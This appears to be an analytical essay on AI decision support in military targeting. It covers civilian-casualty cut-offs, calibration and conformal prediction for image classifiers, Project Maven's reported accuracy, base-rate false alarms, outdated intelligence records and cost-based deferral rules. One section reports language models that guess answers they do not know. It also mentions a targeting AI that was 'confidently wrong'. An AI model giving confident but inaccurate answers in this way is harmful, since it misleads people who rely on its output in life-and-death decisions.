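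In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the cut-offs altogether. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". Gersten's experience partly supports this view. When he asked for permission to exceed the limit, his superiors agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. Perhaps he only asked when he had a strong case, and having to wake a general at night may have discouraged weaker requests. But an approver who simply hands the decision back adds no information or judgement, so the escalation does little except cause a delay.

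Among critics of the change, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called the cut-off a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about civilian casualties, and Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Woods and Deptula could both be right, since a low limit may save civilians near the target but lead to more deaths elsewhere by prolonging the war. The article gives no figures that would settle the matter.

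Escalation continued without the number because the 2018 targeting doctrine kept its own threshold for referring strikes to the secretary of defense or the president. In 2022 the Pentagon started a civilian-harm programme that called for deeper analysis before attacks, including live mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended this programme in 2025 and, according to current and former officials, lowered the level at which commanders can authorise lethal force, so fewer decisions now go up the chain of command. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

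Any casualty cut-off depends on the size of the casualty estimate, so it can miss a dangerous strike when too little is known to make a good estimate. On 17 March 2017, US forces bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the accounts given to Central Command conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high. The general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. No cut-off would have caught this strike unless the estimate had already included those civilians, even though the lack of surveillance and the conflicting accounts were signs of how little anyone knew.

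### Two strikes with the same average

Even a sound estimate loses information if the system reduces it to one number. Suppose that strike A will certainly kill two civilians who live above the target. Strike B will probably kill nobody, but there is a 5 per cent chance that families are sheltering in the basement next door, in which case it will kill forty. The expected number of deaths is the same:

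Strike A: 1 × 2 = 2

Strike B: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 40 = 2

A cut-off of five sends neither strike to a senior officer, while a cut-off of one sends both, and the officer sees a "2" for each. Reporting the most likely outcome instead would make strike B look harmless, and reporting only the worst case would make it look like a massacre. Almost any strike in a city has a terrible worst case.

Although a hundred strikes of either kind would kill about 200 people on average, proportionality applies to each attack, and an advantage that justifies two deaths may come nowhere near justifying forty. The treaty forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but this wording does not specify whether to use the average, the most likely outcome or every outcome with a real chance of happening. A commander who knew about strike B's 5 per cent chance of killing forty people and ignored it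 could hardly be called reasonable, even though nobody would expect the strike, in the everyday sense, to kill anyone.

More surveillance will not help with strike A, because the deaths are already certain. The commander can look for another weapon or another time, or judge whether the target is worth two lives. With strike B, a drone could watch the entrance to the basement overnight. If this reliably shows whether there are families inside, the force can attack if the basement is empty and hold off if it is not. Expected deaths would fall from two to zero, but the attack would be delayed by a night, with a one-in-twenty chance that it can't go ahead.

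A useful flag for strike B would show that the most likely outcome is no deaths, but that there is about a 5 per cent chance of forty because families may be using the basement. It would also show that nobody has watched the entrance for four days and that a night of surveillance would probably reveal whether families are there. An analyst should get this case first. The flag for strike A should show that two deaths are almost certain and that more intelligence is unlikely to change this, and the case should go straight to the commander and a legal adviser.

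It also matters where the 5 per cent comes from. If it were the chance that the bomb misses, watching the basement would be pointless and the case should go to the weaponeers. The figure could also rest on data or on a guess, and that matters too. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that the military never checked anticipated deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon replied that it routinely updated the method with strike analysis, but thought it impractical to produce statistics on how well a particular tool worked. Larry Lewis, who worked on a civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, disagreed and pointed to differences between predicted and actual damage. Without comparing predictions with results, nobody can judge how well the stated chances match what happens (their calibration).

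The official formula has the same ambiguity. In the example of the flats, 24 people are in the affected part of the building at night, and multiplying by the casualty factor of 0.25 gives six casualties. The worksheet shows the same figure whether the blast will hurt six of them or there is a one-in-four chance of the building collapsing on all 24.

### Do numbers displace judgement?

Dorsey mainly objects to relying on numbers at all. Proportionality depends on context and has to be judged case by case, whereas a cut-off applies a fixed figure. Dorsey argues that commanders may then stop asking whether the harm is excessive and ask only whether it is under the limit. An early casualty estimate can also act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it even when new information supports a different figure. AI makes this worse because it produces estimates faster and for more targets,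 and presents them as optimised results. Commanders may come to trust these estimates more than their accuracy warrants (automation bias) and, over time, lose the skill of making the judgement themselves. Dorsey's longer article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), warns that this could normalise civilian harm, and insists that forces must take every precaution to avoid harm before and while they weigh it.

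The US instruction itself provides some evidence for this worry. Its fifth basic question is whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision must go higher, but the appendix on casualty estimates repeats only the second half. The appendix restates the proportionality rule soon afterwards, but the procedure leads the analyst towards the comparison with the cut-off. Gersten's account of the first cut-offs, which were meant to end arguments with lawyers, also supports the worry. Dorsey cites an Israeli operator who told *+972 Magazine* that forces in Gaza could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, with up to 20 civilian deaths, without special permission. In the operator's view, proportionality did not exist in practice.

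The reply is that a commander without a casualty estimate still relies on an impression of how dangerous the target is and how empty the street looks, and nobody can check that impression afterwards. A written estimate requires the staff to count the people nearby, and others can find and correct its errors. In Mosul, the general did not know how many people were in the building. According to the investigating officer, knowing this would have made the general's proportionality assessment "drastically different".

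Dorsey accepts that AI tools can improve awareness and sometimes help to protect civilians, which narrows the disagreement. The argument is strongest against cut-offs that are treated as permission to strike. As Holewinski says, people start a discussion when an estimate is above the cut-off, but they may stop discussing a strike when the estimate is below it. The case against the estimates themselves is weaker because Dorsey's claims about anchoring and lost skills in targeting, though plausible, rest mostly on reasoning and on research in other fields. A force could keep the estimate and still require the commander to explain, for every strike with expected civilian deaths, why the advantage justifies them.

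### Uncertainty that a probability does not express

*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a better model could close the remaining gap by estimating the chance that the harm is excessive. It distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information could in principle reduce, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. A doctor can make good use of a 70 per cent likelihood that a patient has a bacterial infection. But if the patient keeps coming back with vague complaints that might point to abuse at home, a percentage would not help the doctor much in deciding whether to ask directly or write the suspicion down. That decision depends on the patient's safety and on professional standards that are still changing.

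Their examples come from medicine and teaching, but the distinction applies well to proportionality. Suppose a system reported an 80 per cent chance that strike A is excessive. This might mean that 80 of 100 trained commanders would refuse the strike. That would be useful to know, but the commander would still not know why they would refuse, and the reasonable commander standard is not decided by majority vote.

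Some philosophers quantify ethical uncertainty by assigning probabilities to moral views and combining them mathematically. Delacroix and colleagues accept that these methods can give an individual a principled way to decide, but object that they can cut short the discussions in which a profession works out its standards. A narrower objection is enough for targeting. Staff who are unsure how many people are in a basement know what to look for, but an 80 per cent chance that civilian harm would be excessive does not show them what to do next.

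They propose that professional communities should decide together how systems express such doubts. In medicine, this might involve doctors, ethicists and patient advocates. For a targeting system, military lawyers and commanders could agree on wording that states the open question, for example that the estimate of two deaths is firm and that somebody must now weigh them against a three-day delay. It is harder to see who would take the place of the patient advocate, since the people in the flats have no representative on the targeting staff.

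By contrast, Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, give proportionality a score. They simulated an hour in which a human planner and an AI system jointly assess a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack could also cut hospital data links and disrupt civilian shipping. Equations track the human's expertise, mental workload and trust in the AI, the AI's competence and authority, and the pair's shared awareness of the situation. In the first half hour, the two learn from each other and the score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. Because the score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, the planners in the model must delay, change or abandon the attack.

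The 44 per cent is a product of the assumptions. No real planners took part and no real operation supplied the data. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values, such as 0.50 for human expertise and 0.40 for trust, and also the weights. In their model, the AI's authority changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the start, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35, so the last two terms cancel and authority grows because of trust alone. If the weight on uncertainty were 0.8, authority would shrink from the first minute. The simulation does not show which weight is closer to reality.

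The treatment of military advantage is a bigger problem. The model makes it depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so it falls when the human stops trusting the AI. But the military advantage of disabling an air-defence network doesn't legally depend on whether a planner trusts the software. The simulation may still be useful for studying how trust and delegated authority affect each other, which experiments with real staff could test, but it does not show that a machine can help people judge proportionality. Maathuis and Cools want to add a stochastic damage estimator, which would give a range of possible outcomes and the probability of each. Without one, the model cannot distinguish two certain deaths from a small chance of forty.

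## What a system can report about its own uncertainty

The software put the chance that the warehouse still stores fuel at 70 per cent. It calculated this figure from the available evidence, but a commander might mistake it for a measured frequency, like the share of bombs that fail to explode. Only testing can show whether claims the software rates at 70 per cent turn out to be true about 70 per cent of the time.

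### From a picture to a percentage

An image classifier assigns each picture a label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting its internal settings until its outputs mostly match those labels. One algorithm for Project Maven might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the programme.

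For each new picture, the classifier calculates a raw score for every label on its list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

If the labels are "fuel store", "covered market" and "vehicle workshop", and a picture of the warehouse gets raw scores of 2.0, 0.8 and −0.1, softmax converts these to 70, 21 and 9 per cent. The system picks "fuel store" and reports 70 per cent as its confidence score.

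The three percentages add up to 100 even if the building is a school and "school" is not on the list. They also depend on the size of the raw scores. Doubling all three scores raises the confidence in "fuel store" to 90 per cent, although the picture and the ranking of the labels stay the same. Training tends to push the scores up because it rewards high confidence on the training pictures, which is one reason classifiers are often overconfident.

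A confidence score may also use a scale other than percentages. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in lending and content moderation, defines confidence for a two-way choice as half the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen label. On that scale, 70 per cent becomes 0.42 and 90 per cent becomes 1.10. An officer who saw "0.42" beside the warehouse could easily read it as less than an even chance. Explaining the scale would help, but the study also notes that people struggle to interpret confidence scores in general.

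### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols:

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every value of p

Nobody can check this on a single building, which either is a fuel store or is not. Testers need many cases with known answers, which they group by stated confidence. These invented results are for a model that labelled 1,000 buildings:

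| Stated confidence | Buildings | Correct labels | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% | 8 points |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 10 points |

This model is overconfident, most of all where its scores are highest. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by the number of buildings in its group:

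(200 × 2 + 200 × 5 + 300 × 8 + 300 × 10) / 1,000 = 6.8 percentage points

Developers can often reduce this error without retraining the model. They divide all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test pictures. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the model makes as many mistakes as before, but with lower confidence.

A system's stated confidence can be far higher than its accuracy. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an experimental US Air Force targeting AI that, in 2021, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Daniel Simpson, the general who described the test, said "It was confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A confidence score that is 65 percentage points too high is probably worse than no score,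 because an officer without a score would at least have a reason to check the system's output.

A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. In a town where 1 per cent of buildings are military, a model that gives every building a 1 per cent chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but does not help find a target. Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on some types of picture. Suppose a model labels 900 desert pictures and 100 jungle pictures, all with 90 per cent confidence. If 837 of the desert labels and 63 of the jungle labels are correct, overall accuracy is exactly 90 per cent, but 37 per cent of the jungle labels are wrong. Sargeant and colleagues describe the same problem in decisions about people, where predictions tend to be less certain for groups with few examples in the training data.

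These tests all need verified answers, which are scarce in war. Analysts can seldom inspect a building after a strike, and they may never look again at buildings the force did not strike. The test set may then consist mostly of easy, undisputed cases.

### Noise, missing knowledge and unfamiliar pictures

Haze may blur the image of a warehouse, or fuel stores and covered markets may look alike from above. Statisticians call this noise in the data aleatoric uncertainty. More training will not remove it, but an infrared image or a photograph taken from the street might.

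The picture may also be clear to a specialist, but the model's training data may have contained too few fuel stores of this type. Uncertainty caused by such a gap is called epistemic, and developers can reduce it with more labelled examples. Until they do, an analyst who knows the local buildings is likely to be a better judge than the model.

A confidence score means very little when a picture is unlike anything in the training data, because softmax only compares the labels with one another. Project Maven's first algorithms learned from images of things like wedding cakes and bridal veils, Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). On military video, they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus.

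These differences may matter legally. Sargeant and colleagues cite an argument that uncertainty from estimation and modelling is the modeller's legal responsibility, while noise is a general risk. Their subject is discrimination law, but the argument applies fairly well to the duty to verify a target. A force can do little about haze in the minutes before a strike, but it can find out months earlier that its model has never processed a picture of a local school.

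### Agreement among several models

To separate noise from missing knowledge, developers can train several models from different random starting points, or on different samples of the data, and compare their answers. Below, five models estimate the chance that a building is a fuel store, first from picture A and then from picture B:

Picture A: 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 per cent

Picture B: 20, 40, 95, 97 and 98 per cent

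Both sets average 70 per cent. For picture A, all five models give nearly the same middling answer, which suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous. For picture B, three are almost certain that it shows a fuel store and two lean the other way, so the result depends on accidents of training. If p is the average and pᵢ is the estimate of each model, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

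The left-hand side is 0.21 for both pictures. The variance, which measures the disagreement, is 0.0002 for picture A but 0.111 for picture B, more than half of the total. A user who sees only "70 per cent" does not get this information. Sargeant and colleagues note that when models disagree like this, the classification can be effectively arbitrary. If another of the five models had been installed, the system might have labelled the same building a market.

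The method assumes that the models make different mistakes. Five models trained on the same desert pictures may all fail in the same way in a jungle, and their agreement would then look like certainty. The same happens if all their training labels come from one outdated database. An adversary can exploit this, since a decoy that fools one model often fools others with similar training.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

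Another check compares each new picture with the training data before anyone relies on the confidence score. A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers that summarise its shapes and textures. Developers store the lists for the training pictures and measure how far a new picture's list is from the nearest stored ones. They set a limit, such as the distance within which 95 per cent of ordinary test pictures fall. The system marks any picture beyond the limit as unfamiliar, however high its confidence score.

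A limit set this way also marks 5 per cent of ordinary pictures, and in a new theatre of war it may mark nearly all of them. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven models with success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A good detector would have given a correct and valuable warning that the model was unreliable there. But if it marked every picture, it would not have helped an analyst decide which one to check first.

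The check also works only if unfamiliar things look unfamiliar. If traders have turned the old warehouse into a market, the inside has changed but the roof has not, so the picture falls well within the limit. An enemy who parks a missile launcher in a market hall is relying on the hall looking the same from above.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers with a stated error rate, instead of one answer with a percentage. Developers first set aside labelled pictures that they did not use in training, say 99, and choose an acceptable error rate, say 10 per cent. For each picture they calculate 1 minus the model's confidence in the true label, so a large result means the model did badly. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

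If the 90th result is 0.82, the system will from then on return every label with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.82, or 18 per cent. For the warehouse, with its 70, 21 and 9 per cent, the set is "fuel store or covered market". A clear picture with 97 per cent for one label would return that label alone. The method guarantees that

P(the true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − error rate

This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be large. The officer also does not have to interpret a percentage, because a set that contains both a military and a civilian label clearly shows that the case is unresolved.

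The guarantee is an average over all cases, so dangerous errors are still possible. If 100 of 10,000 buildings are schools, the sets could omit the label "school" for all of them and add only 1 percentage point to the error rate. Developers can run the procedure separately for each type of building, but then they need enough verified pictures of schools. Errors can also be concentrated in cases that seem certain. If 600 of 1,000 pictures get a single label and all 100 errors are among them, one in six of those labels is wrong.

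Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, which means that the test pictures and the new ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails when the system moves to a new theatre, so a guarantee based on 99 buildings in Afghanistan does not cover buildings in the Philippines. An adversary can also break the assumption deliberately, by finding out what the system recognises and changing how its forces hide.

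Fresh local examples can restore the guarantee, but someone has to collect and verify them. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) includes Manson's account of doing this when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The American algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the software then began to find things in the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. So a force can adapt its models quickly, but it has the fewest local examples in the first days of a campaign, when it may be striking fastest. The war also kept changing what the models had to recognise, for instance when Russian tanks lost their turrets.

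### Maven's published accuracy

The public figures for Maven's image recognition are old and do not all measure the same thing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* describes an Army test, apparently from 2021, in work that relied heavily on Project Maven. AI alone reached 44 per cent and human analysts about 85 per cent. When the AI showed the analysts where to look, they exceeded 95 per cent, and the work took about an hour, down from more than five.

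Bloomberg published Pentagon data in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts. According to Livingstone, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training data emphasised deserts.

These numbers may not describe Maven in late 2026, since they are at least two years old and developers retrain the models. Newer official figures do not seem to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and took over this part of Maven in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also begun to accredit image models against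 formal criteria, with a standard summary sheet for each, and that one of the first two it accredited belongs to Maven. Results broken down by terrain, weather and type of object would be more useful to an officer than a single percentage, because the older models performed much worse outside the conditions they were built for.

The older record also includes successes. Just before one drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view after 40 seconds, and when the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second. But *Point, click, destroy* also reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre. At that rate, it would produce 7,000 incorrect detections across the 700 square kilometres that analysts previously had to search in the Army's work.

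### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector with good test results can produce mostly false alerts if the things it is looking for are rare. Imagine a city of 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. The detector finds 90 per cent of the military buildings and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the others:

Correct alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alerts: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Share of alerts that are right: 90 / (90 + 495) = 15 per cent

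False alerts outnumber correct ones because there are 99 civilian buildings for every military one. Even if developers halved the false-alert rate to 2.5 per cent, only about 27 per cent of alerts would be correct. For nine alerts in ten to be correct, the false-alert rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

The same arithmetic can leave a model badly calibrated. Developers often train a detector on roughly equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, so that it gets enough examples of each. The detector would flag 90 per cent of the military buildings in such a set and 5 per cent of the civilian ones, so about 95 per cent of its alerts would be right. A model calibrated on that set would also report about 95 per cent confidence on average for its alerts in the city, where only 15 per cent of them would be right. This could happen even if the pictures were just as sharp and each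 type of building looked exactly as it did in training, because the proportion of military buildings is different.

More of the same detector's alerts are right when a larger share of the objects are military. If half are, 95 per cent of its alerts are right. Manson reports hearing the argument that, in a war in the western Pacific, almost anything the algorithm finds in a given stretch of sea would be an enemy vessel once civilian ships have had time to leave. The argument holds only if those ships have left, which a detector that only finds ships cannot confirm.

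A second source of evidence can help a great deal. If intercepted signals have the same error rates as the image detector, and the force keeps only the buildings that both sources mark, 81 military and about 25 civilian buildings remain. About 77 per cent of the alerts are then right, although the force now misses 19 military buildings instead of 10. Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, similarly told Defense One (2025) that to distinguish a combatant from a non-combatant "you need to have layers". The gain depends on the sources making their mistakes independently. If the people interpreting the signals had looked up the building in the same database that supplied the image model's labels, the second source might add almost nothing.

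### Confident answers from old records

Any probability a model reports is conditional on its inputs. If an entry from eight years ago lists a warehouse as a fuel store, and the software treats that entry as current, the model can calculate correctly and still give the wrong answer.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much the date matters. Say the analyst who wrote the entry was 98 per cent likely to be right, and 5 per cent of such buildings change their use each year. Ignoring buildings that change back, the chance that the warehouse is still a fuel store is

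0.98 × 0.95⁸ = 0.65

A system that ignores the date would report 98 per cent where 65 per cent is justified. If 10 per cent of buildings change each year, the justified figure drops to 42 per cent. Few forces can know the true rate of change for an enemy's warehouses, and war probably raises it as people flee, shops close and armies requisition buildings.

Calibration tests may not reveal an outdated database entry. If testers take their "known answers" from the same database, the entry counts as the truth, and the test marks the model correct for repeating it. Several models trained on the database would also give the same answer, and a detector of unfamiliar pictures would not flag an ordinary roof. Livingstone notes that the coordinates for the school in Minab reportedly came from outdated intelligence.

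### Flags that need no confidence score

Software can catch many such cases by checking the records behind a target. The simplest check is the age of the information, meaning the time since a person or sensor last observed the building. The US instruction on collateral damage already has a rule of this type for imagery more than 90 days old. By this measure, the information in the warehouse entry is still eight years old even if someone copied it into a new database last month or a board validated it last Tuesday.

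Software can also compare sources and flag a conflict. If the database lists a fuel store where a civilian map lists a market, the system can alert an analyst without working out which is right. It does need a record of each claim's provenance, meaning where the claim originally came from. Three reports that all repeat the database entry are one source, and counting them as three would make the entry seem better confirmed than it is.

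A missing check is even easier to detect. A blank field can show that nobody has searched the no-strike list, sent a risky target to vetting or watched the site for civilians. The system should flag missing dates separately, because the age check would otherwise skip undated records, which are the worst kept.

These flags still work in a new theatre because a record's age is measured the same way everywhere. An adversary cannot change the age of an old record, but it can plant a new false report, so a recent date does not prove that a record is correct. The flags also do not measure how likely an error is. An old record of a dam is probably still correct, while last week's report of troops in a school may already be wrong, so the age limit should depend on the type of object. If most of the database is old, the age check will flag most of it, and choosing a cut-off will be as hard as it is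 for confidence scores.

### Language models that guess

Maven's users rely on large language models to search and summarise documents. These models generate text piece by piece and assign each piece a probability, which measures how well the piece continues the text, not whether the resulting statement is true. A model can therefore assign a high probability to every piece of a fluent sentence that contains a false date.

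The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. At launch, its test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The test's "hallucination rate" takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The October figures below come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the November figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

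| Model | Developer | Tested | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

The 59 per cent rate is not the share of all answers that were wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly of all the models, but it has a poor record of declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

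The two Google models show the trade-off. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed on 11 per cent of the rest, giving about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48 per cent correctly, with about 2 wrong answers per 100. Per 100 questions, Carbon therefore gave ten more correct answers but also two or three more wrong ones, while Argon left half the questions unanswered.

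Developers can change how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) points out that tests which do not penalise wrong answers give laboratories a reason to train models to attempt every question. It reports that OpenAI cut the rate from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, however, guesses more often than its predecessor.

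The questions test what a model can recall from memory, so the rates may be quite different when it has a file of military documents to search. But a model could still invent an answer. If an officer asks when anyone last inspected the warehouse and the documents don't give a date, the model could supply one that looks the same on the screen as a real date. Developers can guard against this by having the software display the passage that supports each factual answer and flag any answer for which it finds none.

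## Rules for deciding which cases go to a person

Developers need a deferral rule to determine which cases the system handles and which it passes to a person. An estimate alone, such as a 70 per cent chance that the warehouse is still a fuel store, is not enough to decide this. In a decision-support system, handling a case means either listing the target without a flag or leaving it off the list. Somebody still approves any attack on an unflagged target, but sees nothing to suggest that it needs a closer look than the others.

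### From the reject option to learning to defer

The classic deferral rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published an analysis of the "reject option", which lets such a machine leave a character for a person to inspect. Suppose that a misread character carries a penalty of 1 and a rejected one a penalty of t. The machine should then reject any character whose chance of being misread is greater than t. If t is 0.05, it names a character when its best guess has a 96 per cent chance of being right and rejects one when that chance is 94 per cent. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

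Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, so it doesn't account for the fact that people also find some cases hard. Since 2018, researchers working on "learning to defer" have trained systems on past cases together with the decisions people made about them, so that the system also learns where those people tend to go wrong. It may keep a difficult case because reviewers do even worse on it, or refer a fairly easy one because the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

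In its general form, the rule is to refer a case if

expected cost of the system's best decision > cost of review + expected cost of the reviewer's errors

### The rule with numbers

Let a wrongful strike cost 100, a missed target 10 and a review 1. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. If p is the probability that the target is lawful, the system's two options have these expected costs:

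Propose the strike: 100 × (1 − p)

Leave the target out: 10 × p

For the warehouse, with p at 0.70, proposing the strike has an expected loss of 30 and leaving it out has an expected loss of 7. The system's best decision on its own is to leave it out, but referring the case to a reviewer who never makes mistakes has an expected loss of only 1, so the case goes to the reviewer. Referral to a perfect reviewer is better whenever both of the system's own options have an expected loss above 1, which is true for every p between 0.10 and 0.99.

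Reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer approves 4 per cent of unlawful targets and rejects 40 per cent of lawful ones. The expected loss from these errors is 0.04 × 100 = 4 if the target is unlawful and 0.40 × 10 = 4 if it is lawful. Adding 1 for the review itself gives a total of 5. The system now refers only cases with a probability of being lawful between 0.50 and 0.95, which still includes the warehouse. But it now drops a building with a 40 per cent chance of being lawful from the list without review, and sends one with a 96 per cent chance forward without a flag.

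Which cases go to a reviewer depends on the kind of mistakes the reviewer makes as well as their number. A reviewer who wrongly approves one in ten unlawful targets and wrongly rejects one in ten lawful ones would receive the cases where p is between 0.58 and 0.98. The lower edge rises because wrongly approving an unlawful target is the worse mistake, and a reviewer has more chances to make it when p is low.

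If the loss assigned to a review is more than about 9.1, the rule refers nothing, because the system's loss on even the hardest case is no more than that. It also refers nothing to a reviewer who approves everything, since the result would be the same as proposing every strike, plus the loss from the review. This makes sense mathematically, but it is a poor guide for an armed force because the formula takes the reviewer's error rate as given. A commander who discovers that a reviewer approves everything should find out why, and perhaps give that person more time or better information.

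### Where the rule conflicts with the law

The costs in the example make one wrongful strike as bad as ten missed targets. The law of war sets no such ratio, and small changes to it can reverse a recommendation. Suppose that no reviewer is available and the staff raise the cost of a missed target from 10 to 50 because the missiles threaten a convoy. The system would then propose a strike at any probability above 0.67 instead of 0.91. The warehouse would move from "leave out" to "strike" although nobody had learned anything new about it. This method is another form of the balance that Schmitt and Schauss propose, and it has the same weakness.

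Setting a very high penalty for a wrongful strike does not solve the problem. With a penalty of 10,000 and the reviewer who lets through 4 per cent of unlawful targets, the system would leave out every target with less than about a 99 per cent chance of being lawful, neither recommending it nor referring it to the reviewer. Some people might welcome that result, but the law does not require it.

The more serious conflict is at the upper edge of the band. When the penalty for a review is set at 5, the rule lets through a target with a 96 per cent chance of being lawful without review, because the penalty outweighs the expected benefit of catching the one mistake in 25. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target has no such exemption. If an analyst could check the date of the last observation in two minutes, that check is probably feasible, whatever the score.

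The score may also be high because of an error that a check would find. Software that ignores the age of the warehouse entry reports 98 per cent instead of about 65. That puts the case above the band, so it never goes to a reviewer, who might have noticed the date.

The lower edge raises fewer legal problems. A force that leaves a real fuel store off its list may have made a military mistake, but it has not attacked anyone unlawfully. Developers could therefore weigh the relative harm of different errors fairly freely when deciding which unlikely targets to drop. For proposed strikes, the rule is easier to defend for allocating extra attention, such as a second analyst or a night of surveillance, after every target has had the legally required verification.

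### Withholding the answer or slowing the user down

When a case falls below the confidence threshold, the system can withhold its prediction or show it with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues call the first option selective abstention, which leaves the user to judge the case unaided. In the second, selective friction, the user sees the prediction with its confidence score and may also face a delay or an extra step. In both designs, predictions above the threshold appear without a score.

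They prefer friction to abstention, mainly because of British discrimination law. Abstention would more often leave people from groups with little training data to unaided human judgement, with all its biases. The legal argument, which concerns lending and content moderation, does not apply to targeting, but a version of the practical problem does. A model trained on desert towns would abstain mostly in jungle towns, where the analysts may also be new to the area.

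One advantage of abstention in targeting is that an analyst who has not seen the machine's answer provides an independent check, since seeing "fuel store, 70 per cent" may lead an analyst to look for signs of fuel. A system can preserve this independence and still provide an answer by showing it only after the analyst has classified the building. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, reports that delays of this kind can reduce over-reliance on medical software, although users liked the most effective versions least.

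Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that "friction is not inefficiency", because slowing people down gives them room for verification, doubt and legal assessment. That seems right, even if buyers who wanted speed see the friction as a defect, but only when people have something to do with the extra time. For example, a 30-second delay before the "approve" button becomes active gives the officer no new evidence about the target.

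### Four kinds of flag

Developers can flag a case in at least four ways, which differ most in what happens when nobody has time to deal with it.

| Design | What it does | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory notice | Shows a warning beside the target | The strike can go ahead with the warning unread |
| Notice that needs an answer | Asks for a written reason before approval | The target waits, or somebody types a quick answer |
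| Block | Prevents approval until someone records a specific check | There is no strike unless someone overrides the block |
| Automatic referral | Sends the case to a more senior approver | The case waits, and a setting determines what silence means |

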